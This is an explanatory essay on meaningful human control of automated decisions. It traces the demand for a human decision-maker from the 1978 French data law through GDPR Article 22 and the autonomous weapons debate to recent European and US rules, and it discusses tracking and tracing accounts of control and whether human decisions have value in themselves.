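# Meaningful Human Control of Automated Decisions: Value in Itself and Value as a Safeguard for Justice

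## Automated decisions and the demand for a human decision-maker

Meaningful human control of automated decisions is the idea that when a computer system is used to judge a person, for example by scoring a loan application or a claim for benefits, a human should understand the judgement, be able to change it and answer for it. Lawmakers have written versions of the idea into data protection law since the 1970s, and campaigners and diplomats have debated human control of autonomous weapons since 2013. Some supporters expect human control to produce better and fairer decisions, while others hold that people have a claim to a human decision even where an automated one would be just as good.

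An imaginary benefits agency uses software to compare each claim form with tax records and past claims, then score how likely the claim is to be ineligible. The software recommends refusal above a certain score. A caseworker then opens the file, sees the score and the recommendation, and either signs the refusal letter or, if she disagrees, awards the benefit. One claimant is a seasonal farm worker whose earnings fluctuate through the year, which the software treats as a sign of undeclared income. He receives a refusal letter signed by the caseworker.

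An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely settles through a score or recommendation. The farm worker is the *decision subject*, the person about whom the agency decides. The agency's refusal may well be an automated decision under this definition, even though a human signed it. Many statutes cover only decisions based solely on a machine's output, which gives an agency a reason to add a human signature.

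Engineers and lawyers describe people's positions relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. The caseworker is *in the loop* because no refusal goes out until she approves it. If the software sent the letters itself while a supervisor watched a screen and could stop any of them, the supervisor would be *on the loop*. The managers who chose the software, set the score that triggers a refusal and can withdraw the system are *over the loop*, though they may never read a claim. These labels identify a person's position but not what the person does in it. A caseworker who has ninety seconds for each file and cannot see the reasons behind a score is as much in the loop as one who telephones the claimant.

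Supporters expect human control to secure fair outcomes, fair procedure and inclusiveness. Outcomes are fair when eligible claimants receive the benefit and wrongful refusals are not concentrated in one group, such as migrants or people with irregular work. Procedure is fair when the agency applies the same rules to everyone, gives reasons, listens to claimants and corrects its mistakes on appeal. An agency can meet one of these criteria without the others, for example by paying a claimant the right amount without ever listening to them. Inclusiveness is the extent to which all affected people, including those a system serves badly, can get a hearing and have their circumstances considered. It matters most to someone like the farm worker, whose circumstances the form's designers did not anticipate.

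### The French law of 1978 and its descendants

The legal demand for a human decision began in France, with a scandal about databases. In early 1974 the public learned of SAFARI, a government project to link the state's files on citizens through a single identifier. The prime minister barred departments from connecting further files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission of inquiry. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few actual infringements of liberty, but its members worried about what was coming. They wrote that to computerise a task is to follow a model, and that a model is fully just only if it and its variants can deal with every case. They also wrote that an official who cannot analyse a complicated model has only common sense to set against it, so power passes in practice to the specialists who built it. They advised treating such a model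 as one tool among others and never relying on its conclusions alone. They were writing about large planning models, for transport networks or river basins, but the law that followed applied a similar rule to decisions about individuals.

The government's 1976 draft barred courts and public administration from basing a decision that assessed a person's behaviour solely on automated processing. In the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), Parliament extended this rule to private decisions and barred courts from basing such decisions even partly on an automated profile. A separate article gives people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone uses the results against them.

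Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the reasons for the ban to a 1977 parliamentary report. The legislators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", though they admitted that human decisions are fallible too. They also feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where someone has to interpret the law. Djeffal points out that these fears were about the future, since hardly any such systems existed. The reasons also differ in kind. An agency could in principle prevent this flight from responsibility by making somebody answer for each decision. The loss of a "humane character" is harder to classify, because it may mean that decisions turn out harsher, or that something is wrong with a machine's judgement however mild it is.

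For more than a decade the idea hardly spread. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection, did not cover automated decisions, and Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, found that less than a handful of countries had such a rule before the European Union acted. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 then obliged every member state to adopt one. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects on them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for instance, their creditworthiness or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relied on an exception to refuse someone had to protect that person's legitimate interests, for example by letting them give their point of view.

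The European Commission, which drafted the directive, defended the rule in 1990 by arguing that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. They lose that chance, it said, when a powerful institution decides solely on their "data shadow", the image of them in its records. In 1992 it added that a human decision-maker may give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective and incontrovertible, and so abdicate responsibility. That concern is about decisions in which a human still takes part, but the right applied only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

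Bygrave narrowed the gap by reading "solely" to include decisions that formally belong to a person, if neither that person nor anyone else actively assessed the machine's result before it became the decision. So the farm worker could invoke the right if the caseworker merely signed the refusal, but not if she examined the case. Invoking it would gain him little, because on Bygrave's reading the agency would have to review critically the criteria behind the refusal but would not have to change them. Bygrave also suggested that the insult of being judged by a machine might in some circumstances count as a significant effect by itself. A claimant could make that complaint even if the refusal was accurate.

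The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 to replace the directive, keeps the core of the rule. Article 22 grants a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may still automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, if the law permits it, or if the person consents. The Commission had rejected consent as a ground in the 1990s. In some of these cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

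The European Parliament's 2014 draft went further, covering decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and requiring both a human assessment and an explanation. "Predominantly" would have covered a benefits agency that relies largely on automated scores, whether or not an official signs the decision. Negotiators removed the word. Djeffal describes the law's development as a move from a flat prohibition to a rule that distinguishes lawful from unlawful automation. Lawyers still dispute whether Article 22 forbids the decisions it describes or only gives people a right that they must invoke. Detailed legal tests now address how much a reviewer must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated.

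The rule has spread well beyond Europe. Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), lists China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, consumer laws in several US states, an African Union convention that entered into force in June 2023, and a modernised Convention 108. He argues that the right to a human decision is developing from an ordinary legal right into a human right, which everyone holds, nobody can forfeit and states have a duty to protect. On his account, new human rights typically gain acceptance through a moral claim, an analysis showing that the problem warrants a new right, and broad political support across nations. He finds the first two in the laws' preambles and explanatory reports. The drafters tend not to assert broad support, though he expects that to change.

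The number of statutes is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the agreement among them comes from copying. In Djeffal's comparison of national laws, Albania and Armenia have provisions identical or very close to the 1995 directive, and Morocco and Senegal followed the original French ban. Shany himself notes that the laws differ on which decisions the right covers, how much human involvement it requires, and whether it works as a ban, an opt-out or an appeal.

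The moral claims he collects also differ in whether better software would answer them. Fears of discrimination and arbitrariness would lose their force against software that discriminated less than caseworkers do. Better software would not obviously answer another claim, that algorithmic decisions lack empathy and replace a human being with a "data shadow".

### "Meaningful human control", from weapons to welfare

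The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits it to Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons and is unrelated to the articles of the GDPR. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 pointed to a contradiction in British policy. A minister had told parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and treated this as lawful if the system could properly apply the rules of war.

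Article 36 replied that requiring "human control" rules out little, because a human sets the parameters of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. It asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. Under its conditions, operators and planners must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects, a person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked diplomats in Geneva when human control ceases to be meaningful. In a later briefing (2015), it gave the plainest example of failure, a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them to.

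Accuracy was only part of the concern. Article 36 also argued that the rules of war call for moral judgement by people who are free to obey or break them, so even a machine that solved the targeting problem would change the nature of the law. This argument is close to the objection that killing by machine offends human dignity.

Many states welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than the call for a ban. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) suggest that this was because the phrase left room for some autonomous functions, made sense to people without technical training, and let negotiators avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. Its vagueness probably helped too. UNIDIR observed that the idea appealed intuitively to many parties without a precise definition, and that speakers were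 already dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some took control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, while others thought that reliable and predictable design could be enough, with nobody in the loop.

The phrase was so loose that it was easy to apply to civilian life. Abbink and colleagues say it spread because someone has to decide what role humans should keep wherever a system performs tasks that affect people's interests. The handbook they introduce applies the concept to automated vehicles, care robots, and recommender and decision-support systems, a category that includes the benefits software. One of their examples is recruitment software that steers the judgement of the people hiring. They also warn against overrating human control, since a self-driving car, unlike a human driver, cannot get drunk.

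Article 36's conditions fit the caseworker fairly well. She takes a positive action by signing. Whether she has adequate information depends on what the screen shows her besides the score, and whether she is accountable depends on whether anyone can make her justify the refusal. But these conditions all concern the people who operate the system, whereas the European Commission had started from the person affected by the decision and his interest in taking part. An agency could inform its caseworker fully and hold her to account, and still never ask the farm worker about his earnings. Unlike someone killed in an attack, a person refused benefits can appeal to a second official or a tribunal, so a civil system has more points at which human control might enter.

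In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). A month earlier, Pope Leo XIV had told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). The demand for human control is widespread, but those who make it seldom explain whether they want it because it prevents bad decisions or because even a good decision by a machine would lack something.

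One question is whether human control of an automated decision is good in itself. If it is, the farm worker loses something when a machine alone refuses him, even if the refusal is correct, well explained and open to appeal. A second question is whether human control works as a safeguard for justice, that is, whether involving a caseworker actually makes refusals more accurate, more equal between groups and more attentive to people whom the software misreads. Experiments and records of real decisions can help answer the second question but not the first. If the agency discovered that its caseworkers approve every recommendation unread, it would know that its safeguard had failed, but not whether the farm worker had a claim to have a person decide his case.

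## When human control counts as meaningful

Article 36 listed what people must know and do before an attack, but it did not say what makes control meaningful in general. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers of technology at Delft, gave an influential answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They drew it from the debate about free will, in which philosophers ask what it takes for people to control their own actions and so be responsible for them.

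Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control", which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who stays indoors while someone in the street needs help may see the reasons to go out, but the phobia prevents them from acting on those reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. When people act through a machine, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's requirements into two conditions for meaningful human control, *tracking* and *tracing*.

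### Tracking and tracing

A system satisfies tracking if it is "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that the system includes both the software and the people and institutions around it, so a benefits system includes its caseworkers and their instructions.

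The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that people know something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. Suppose rain interrupts a Wimbledon final and the broadcaster shows the end of last year's match, which Federer won. A viewer who mistakes it for the live match concludes that Federer is champion, and later that day he wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief is true, but the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost.

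Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to machines. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The software that refuses the farm worker has a similar fault. It reacts to fluctuating earnings rather than undeclared ones, so it would refuse him no matter how honestly he filled in the form.

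Tracking requires a system to represent the facts correctly and to change its behaviour when people's reasons for acting change. The system need not do either perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work with probabilities, and say that someone has to set a threshold of reliability for each purpose. One wrongful refusal therefore does not show that the agency's system fails the condition, but a predictable failure for everyone with seasonal work is more serious.

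Tracing requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The name refers to tracing responsibility back to an earlier moment, as when a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the decision to drink before driving. Responsibility can also be traced to other people. A pilot who neglects to check a plane's collision-avoidance system may be responsible for what it later does. If the pilot could not have found the fault, responsibility may lie with the system's designers, who have a duty to make such checks possible.

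Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and feel responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which everyone means well but nobody meets this condition. The programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

These conditions explain why being in the loop is not enough for control. People in the loop may be unable to influence the parts of the process that matter most, or may know too little to influence them sensibly. Even those with real influence may misjudge what the machine can do.

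Being in the loop is not necessary either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, in reply to critics of autonomous weapons who hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. A commander who understands a weapon and sends it only where it will behave as intended may control it without approving each shot. They doubt that many commanders currently understand such weapons well enough, or that a rule making commanders responsible would by itself give them that understanding.

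On their account, a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if a commander knowingly uses it to win a battle when it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is plainly to blame. By the same reasoning, benefits software is under meaningful human control if directors chose it because it saves money by wrongly refusing many people. Control of this kind ensures that someone is to blame for an unjust system, but it does not make the system just.

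### Two caseworkers

Suppose the agency gives its caseworker eight seconds for each claim and shows her only the score. The farm worker's payslips would show that he works at harvest time, but she never sees them. Her decision would be the same whatever they contained, so her signature does not make the system more responsive to the relevant reasons. The software alone may still get most claims right. If so, the system tracks the relevant reasons for most claimants, but not for the farm worker.

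She does not satisfy tracing, because nobody has told her what the score measures or where it goes wrong. Kozlovski discusses a similar case from Baum and colleagues, in which an executive named Herbert rejects a job applicant because accredited software recommended it. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it is not. Kozlovski argues that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, cannot justify the rejection and has not shown himself to be prejudiced. He formally made the decision, but he did little more than pass on the software's recommendation.

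A manager at the agency might satisfy tracing instead, if she knows that the software misreads irregular earnings and accepts that claimants may blame her for it. But the caseworker's signature makes this less likely. The manager may assume that caseworkers catch the software's mistakes, while the caseworkers, who answer for what they sign, assume that the software is sound. They are then in the same position as the programmers and the commanders. A nominal review, in which a human approves the machine's output without really examining it, can therefore create the gap in responsibility that people expect it to close.

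Now suppose that the caseworker has the whole file, an hour to study it and the authority to award the benefit without asking anyone. She can read the payslips, check when the harvest was and telephone the farm worker. If she would refuse him on one set of payslips and pay him on another, the system responds through her to reasons that the software doesn't take into account. But the file, the time and the authority only make this possible. If she still goes along with every score, the system responds to those reasons no better than before. Only evidence of how she decides cases can show whether she does.

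To satisfy tracing, she also needs to know that the software tends to misread earnings like the farm worker's, which his file does not show. The agency could teach her this or show her the software's error rates. If she knows this and accepts that he may blame her for a wrongful refusal, she has both the understanding and the responsibility that tracing requires.

The agency could also meet both conditions without a caseworker on every file. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists could remain under control if it had its own lane. Likewise, the agency could let the software decide only claims from people with one steady wage and send all others to caseworkers. If a manager understood the software and answered for it, the system would be under meaningful human control even though no person had decided the steady-wage claims. Someone who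 wants a person to consider their case is therefore asking for something other than meaningful human control.

### Degrees of control and disputed reasons

Tracing is a yes-or-no matter, since either somebody meets it or nobody does. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, who also asks whether control can be good in itself, treats it as something people have more or less of. He collects five dimensions of control from the literature:

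- whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions
- how well one understands it
- whether one can monitor it
- whether one can intervene, and how precisely and easily
- whether one can change, update or stop it

A person who fully had all of these would have the most control possible, especially if it held up across many circumstances. Usually, different people have different parts. The hurried caseworker can intervene in a single claim but has little other control. Her managers can change or withdraw the software, its supplier understands it best, and the agency's statisticians may be the only people who monitor it. Nyholm's point about changing circumstances also applies to the careful caseworker, who may have firm control over her files in a quiet week and lose it when a backlog builds up.

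Such a list can be used to identify what a particular arrangement lacks, which gives more guidance on what to fix than a verdict of "no meaningful control." However, it does not show whether anybody is responsible. An agency could score well on every dimension but have each part in a different office, so that nobody both understands the software and is accountable for it.

Another open question is whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant in the circumstances. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, whose proposal Kozlovski discusses, distinguishes the reasons that motivate people from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of an act. A caseworker's wish to meet a savings target may motivate her to refuse a claim, but the claimant's low income is a normative reason to pay it, even if it motivates no one at the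 agency.

Veluwenkamp argues that the system should track normative reasons, because the theory behind the account depends on them. People addicted to a drug act on a motive, the craving, but we doubt that they are in control because they lack the ability to act on their good reasons to stop. On this reading, the directors who bought harsh software to save money no longer count so easily as having meaningful control. Their system serves their motives but does not respond to the reasons to pay eligible people.

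A drawback of this change is that knowing which reasons a system tracks may no longer show who controls it. The farm worker's low income is as much a reason for the manager or the software's designer to want him paid as it is for the caseworker. If reasons like this belong to nobody in particular, tracing alone has to settle who is responsible. Kozlovski adds that ignoring people's actual wishes can look wrong, as when a self-driving car refuses to take a gambling addict to a casino. That objection is weaker for public benefits, because officials are not entitled to have claims decided according to their private wishes, even if passengers are entitled to choose a bad destination.

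Kozlovski's own criticism concerns cases where the reasons do not settle the choice. In Joseph Raz's example, a person must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, and often it does not. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination* and believes it is common.

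A benefits agency might face such a case if it had one emergency grant left and two applicants, one about to be evicted and the other caring for a disabled child. Software could rank them by giving each circumstance a numerical weight. Kozlovski objects that this would mean inventing a unit of measurement where none may exist. Tracking helps little here, since a decision in favor of either applicant would respond to good reasons.

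Tracing also becomes harder to satisfy. In another of Kozlovski's examples, a doctor follows a system's recommendation to give an organ to patient A rather than patient B. She cannot justify the choice by citing A's age, because other facts favour B. To justify it, she would need to know how the designers weighed the competing considerations. Some theorists propose that software make no recommendation in such cases, but if such cases are common, the software could make few recommendations.

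Ruth Chang, a philosopher of practical reason, thinks that people can resolve these cases by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. If Chang is right, when the caseworker signs the software's ranking, the weights its designers chose replace a commitment that she could have made herself. The problem should be rare in ordinary benefit claims, because the law sets out who is eligible. It is more pressing in hiring, sentencing and the award of discretionary grants.

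### What the law counts as a human decision

Legislators have mostly regulated decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as in Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that this wording encourages humanwashing, which, by analogy with greenwashing, means making a system look good, for instance by mentioning a "human in the loop", without disclosing its possible drawbacks. They note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, created the same incentive by excluding systems in which a human played a role.

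They also dislike the word "loop". A remote-controlled robot has a real loop, because information flows from its sensors to the operator and instructions flow back. A decision about a loan or a benefit has no such return path. Being "in the loop" may then mean only that somebody is kept informed, as it does among colleagues.

Under joint guidelines issued by European regulators in 2018, a token gesture, such as a signature added for show, does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied scores while lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an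 automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It noted that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. It also feared a gap in protection, because a lender usually cannot explain a score that someone else produced.

The ruling shifts attention from whether a person took part to how much the score counted. An agency should therefore not be able to defend a decision by pointing to the hurried caseworker's signature, although the Court was not dealing with an agency that both produces the score and decides. But strong reliance on a score is hard to distinguish from well-founded agreement with it. A caseworker who studies every file and agrees with the software 97 times in 100, because it is good, has the same agreement rate as one who studies none and overrules it at random 3 times in 100. Only the first would overrule the score because a file contradicted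 it.

Since February 2026, under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, had already interpreted it in non-binding guidance. Reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they must weigh it up, look at all the input data and consider other factors. Wilson and colleagues complain that suppliers and academic papers rarely explain how to achieve this.

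In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which still guides sentencing in Wisconsin, Eric Loomis objected that the judge had consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending and whose maker kept its method secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must include written warnings about the score's limitations. It would be hard to detect a judge who started from the score and found the other factors afterwards. The ruling also doesn't require the judge to understand how the program works, though tracing would probably require someone to understand it.

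California's privacy regulator has written a more exact test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. A business counts as having human involvement only if its decision-maker knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A caseworker with only eight seconds and a score would fail this test if she worked for a lender. The review condition is especially useful because it covers what the person does as well as what she is able to do.

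Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns people's ability to oversee high-risk systems effectively, such as those that score benefit claims or job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, monitor them, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop them. Overseers should also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence speaks against it. These abilities cover most of Nyholm's dimensions. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation could meet all these requirements and still have reviewers who approve whatever the system recommends.

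These duties are not yet in force. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for some systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review, the Act forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss workers. An employer who "primarily relies" on one must have a human corroborate the decision, and may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The Act does not define "primarily relies", but once an employee shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

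The bill's weak point is what it accepts as corroboration. An earlier version, summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature, required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". The final text allows the reviewer to use outside evidence, such as witness interviews, but also the data that produced the output. A warehouse worker might have a low productivity score because her scanner often failed to register parcels. A reviewer who compares the score with the scanner's log will find that they agree, however hard she worked. The reviewer will have followed the procedure in good faith and still made the same mistake as the Wimbledon viewer.

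Italy's Legislative Decree 179, whose Article 41 has applied since 23 October 2026, goes further than California by reserving final decisions on hiring, dismissal, discipline and performance assessment to a person with effective and autonomous power to decide. Employees cannot waive this protection. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* interprets this to mean that employers should check that the person can understand the information behind the output, consider the individual's circumstances and depart from the recommendation. Merely approving the output may not be enough. In Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), the lawyer Ugo Ettore Di Stefano says more firmly that the company must show there is a real process behind the signature.

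A dismissal that breaches the rule is void, while under SB 947 an employer faces a civil penalty of $500 per violation and possible lawsuits by public prosecutors. Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026) describes a second Italian decree, which creates a criminal offence related to omitting human oversight measures for high-risk systems.

Emanuele Dagnino, an Italian labour lawyer, is less impressed. In *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, he points out that Article 22 of the GDPR already forbade most such decisions, so the decree mainly removes the exception for decisions that a contract makes necessary. He also thinks the word "final" leaves a loophole, because the decree exempts the earlier stages of recruitment, even when software eliminates candidates. He asks whether an employer could let software reduce the field to two people and then have a manager choose between them on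 its recommendation. The manager might make a genuine choice, but only after the software had made most of the decisions.

On paper, a nominal reviewer fails the Italian test, the Californian privacy test and the British test as the regulator reads it. The same reviewer is more likely to satisfy the AI Act, whose duties concern system design and the choice of overseer, and SB 947, under which checking a score against its own data may suffice. Under all of these laws, it is hard to prove whether a reviewer exercised real control. An employer can document that the reviewer had training, access to the file and the power to disagree. It can also easily produce a few sentences of reasons for each file, which software can draft.

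None of these laws requires tracking, which means that the outcome would have been different if the relevant facts had been different. Authority, competence and information make tracking more likely, but a reviewer can have all three and still agree with every score. An agency could test for tracking directly by slipping files with deliberately wrong scores into the caseworker's queue and counting how many she corrects.

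The laws also seldom require tracing, meaning that at least one person both understands the software's limits and accepts the blame for its effects. They penalise organisations instead. Italian employees can, however, demand an intelligible explanation through a human being, so the employer must find someone able to give it. In another respect, several of these laws are stricter than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. In Italy, for example, a manager must personally make each dismissal, however well the company understands and supervises its software. The conditions give no reason to require this.

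## Value in itself and value as a means

A legislator could defend Italy's rule on dismissals by arguing that it will reduce mistaken dismissals, or that companies owe their workers a decision made by a person, whether or not this prevents mistakes. Instrumental and intrinsic value are not opposites, though people often describe this as a choice between them.

### Two distinctions in goodness

In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (2012) separates two distinctions that philosophers often treat as one. The first is between *final* value, which a thing has if it is worth having for its own sake, and *instrumental* value, which it has if it is worth having for what it brings about. The second is between *intrinsic* value, which in Korsgaard's sense depends only on what the thing is like in itself, and *extrinsic* value, which depends on how the thing relates to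 other things.

The pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation shows that the two contrasts are distinct, because something can be valuable for its own sake without being intrinsically valuable. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen may be good for its own sake. Its special value is not instrumental, since it writes no better than an identical pen from the same workshop. But that value is not intrinsic in Korsgaard's sense either, because it depends on what Lincoln did with the pen. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, explain that philosophers long overlooked such cases because they took valuing a thing for its own sake to be the same as valuing it for the properties it has in itself.

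The question "intrinsic or instrumental?" therefore leaves out things that, like the pen, are valuable for their own sake because of their relations to other things. A caseworker's decision about a claimant might be one of them. It is a relation between two people within an institution, so its value can hardly depend only on what the decision is like in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) keeps the traditional name "intrinsic value" for whatever is valuable for its own sake, whether or not that value depends only on inner properties. In that broader sense, the farm worker can claim that a human decision has intrinsic value.

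Final value may depend on usefulness. In Korsgaard's example, the owner of an enamelled frying pan may treasure it for its own sake, but only because it works. Perhaps a human decision likewise has value of its own only if the person making it is competent and examines the case. Evidence that caseworkers approve every recommendation unread would then show that their decisions lack this value and fail to prevent mistakes. It would still not show that a careful decision has no value beyond its results.

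Some philosophers deny that objects such as pens and pans have final value. W. D. Ross held that only facts do, so any final value would belong to the fact that the pan plays a certain part in someone's life. In the farm worker's case, this would mean valuing the fact that somebody considered his claim, rather than the caseworker's presence or her signature.

### Parts and symbols

A thing can also have what philosophers call *constitutive value*, meaning that it matters as part of something valuable. Listening to a friend's bad news is part of being a friend, not a means of producing friendship later. When a caseworker hears the farm worker's account of his earnings before deciding, she may learn when the harvest was, which is instrumentally useful. Hearing him may also be part of treating him fairly, even if he tells her nothing new.

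If that is right, software that produced the same decisions could not replace the hearing, just as a gift voucher could not replace the friend. But anyone who makes this argument has to name the valuable whole and show that a human decision is a necessary part of it. Fair treatment may require that the farm worker can put his case without requiring that a person decide it. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) also distinguishes things of ultimate concern from things that only contribute to something larger. Nobody needs to care about a caseworker's decision for its own sake, and the ultimate concern could be the farm worker himself.

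Mementos, another of the post's examples, have *symbolic value*. A woman may have no use for her grandmother's ring, but it connects her to someone she loved, and she values that connection for its own sake. A caseworker's signature might likewise express the agency's view that a claimant deserves a person's attention. If the caseworker signed without reading the file, the signature is like a ring that never belonged to the grandmother. A signature's meaning also depends on convention. In a country where software had decided all claims for generations, an unsigned refusal might express nothing in particular.

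Something can also be valuable as a sign of something else that is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a medical test result that is good because it shows that the patient is healthy, though it doesn't make the patient healthy. An agency that pays for careful human review probably takes claimants seriously in other ways too, and claimants may welcome the review as evidence of this. If the review were valuable only as evidence, it would stop being valuable once claimants had better evidence.

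### Procedures that find a just result and procedures that create one

Whether people should judge a procedure only by its results depends partly on whether they can define a just result without referring to the procedure. John Rawls drew the relevant distinctions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). When two people share a cake, an equal division is fair, and they can secure it by letting one cut and the other choose. Rawls calls this *perfect procedural justice*, because there is an independent standard for the result and a procedure guaranteed to meet it. A criminal trial is *imperfect procedural justice*, because the just result is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no court can guarantee it.

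In a fair lottery, by contrast, only the draw makes it just for one ticket-holder rather than another to win. This is a case of *pure procedural justice*, in which the result is just because the procedure was actually carried out. An organiser who skips the draw and gives a ticket-holder the prize cannot defend this by saying that the same person might have won.

Most benefit claims resemble the trial. The law defines who is eligible, so refusing a claimant who meets its conditions is wrong, however attentive the caseworker was. If only the results mattered, the agency should use whichever combination of people and software makes the fewest mistakes and spreads them least unequally. An emergency grant that two applicants need equally badly is closer to the lottery. If the law leaves the choice open, giving the grant to either applicant is not unjust in itself, and the winner is entitled to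 the money because the procedure was fair.

The justice of many decisions depends on both the outcome and the procedure. A statute may allow a sentence of two to five years for burglary. Ten years would be unjust whoever imposed it, but within the range, the justice of a particular sentence may depend partly on how the court reached it. A human decision could then be part of what makes the sentence just. But Rawls's distinctions between kinds of procedural justice do not show that it is, because a lottery, the standard example of a procedure that makes its result just, involves no human judgement.

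Procedural rules can also have value whatever results a society aims for. Smuha (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that applying rules consistently and predictably respects people's legitimate expectations, in a utilitarian society as much as in an egalitarian one. But this doesn't favor caseworkers over software, which is good at applying a rule the same way every time. Smuha illustrates the drawback of such consistency with an automated speeding fine that takes no account of the driver rushing to visit a sick relative in hospital.

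### The equal-results test

The *equal-results test* is a thought experiment that compares two benefits offices. In one office a caseworker studies each file and decides, while in the other software decides alone. Both offices receive the same thousand claims and wrongly refuse the same forty people. They send identical letters explaining their decisions, and claimants from either office can appeal to the same tribunal. The purpose of the comparison is to see whether the software office still lacks anything of value.

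In *Hey AI, Are You Still Deciding or Are You Already Judging?*, Paar and Crompton (2022) raise a similar question about courts. They observe that many people think a human decision has value in itself, and ask whether this intuition is justified and could persist even if AI outperformed judges by every measurable standard. Their case for human judges draws on what people owe one another, including answerability.

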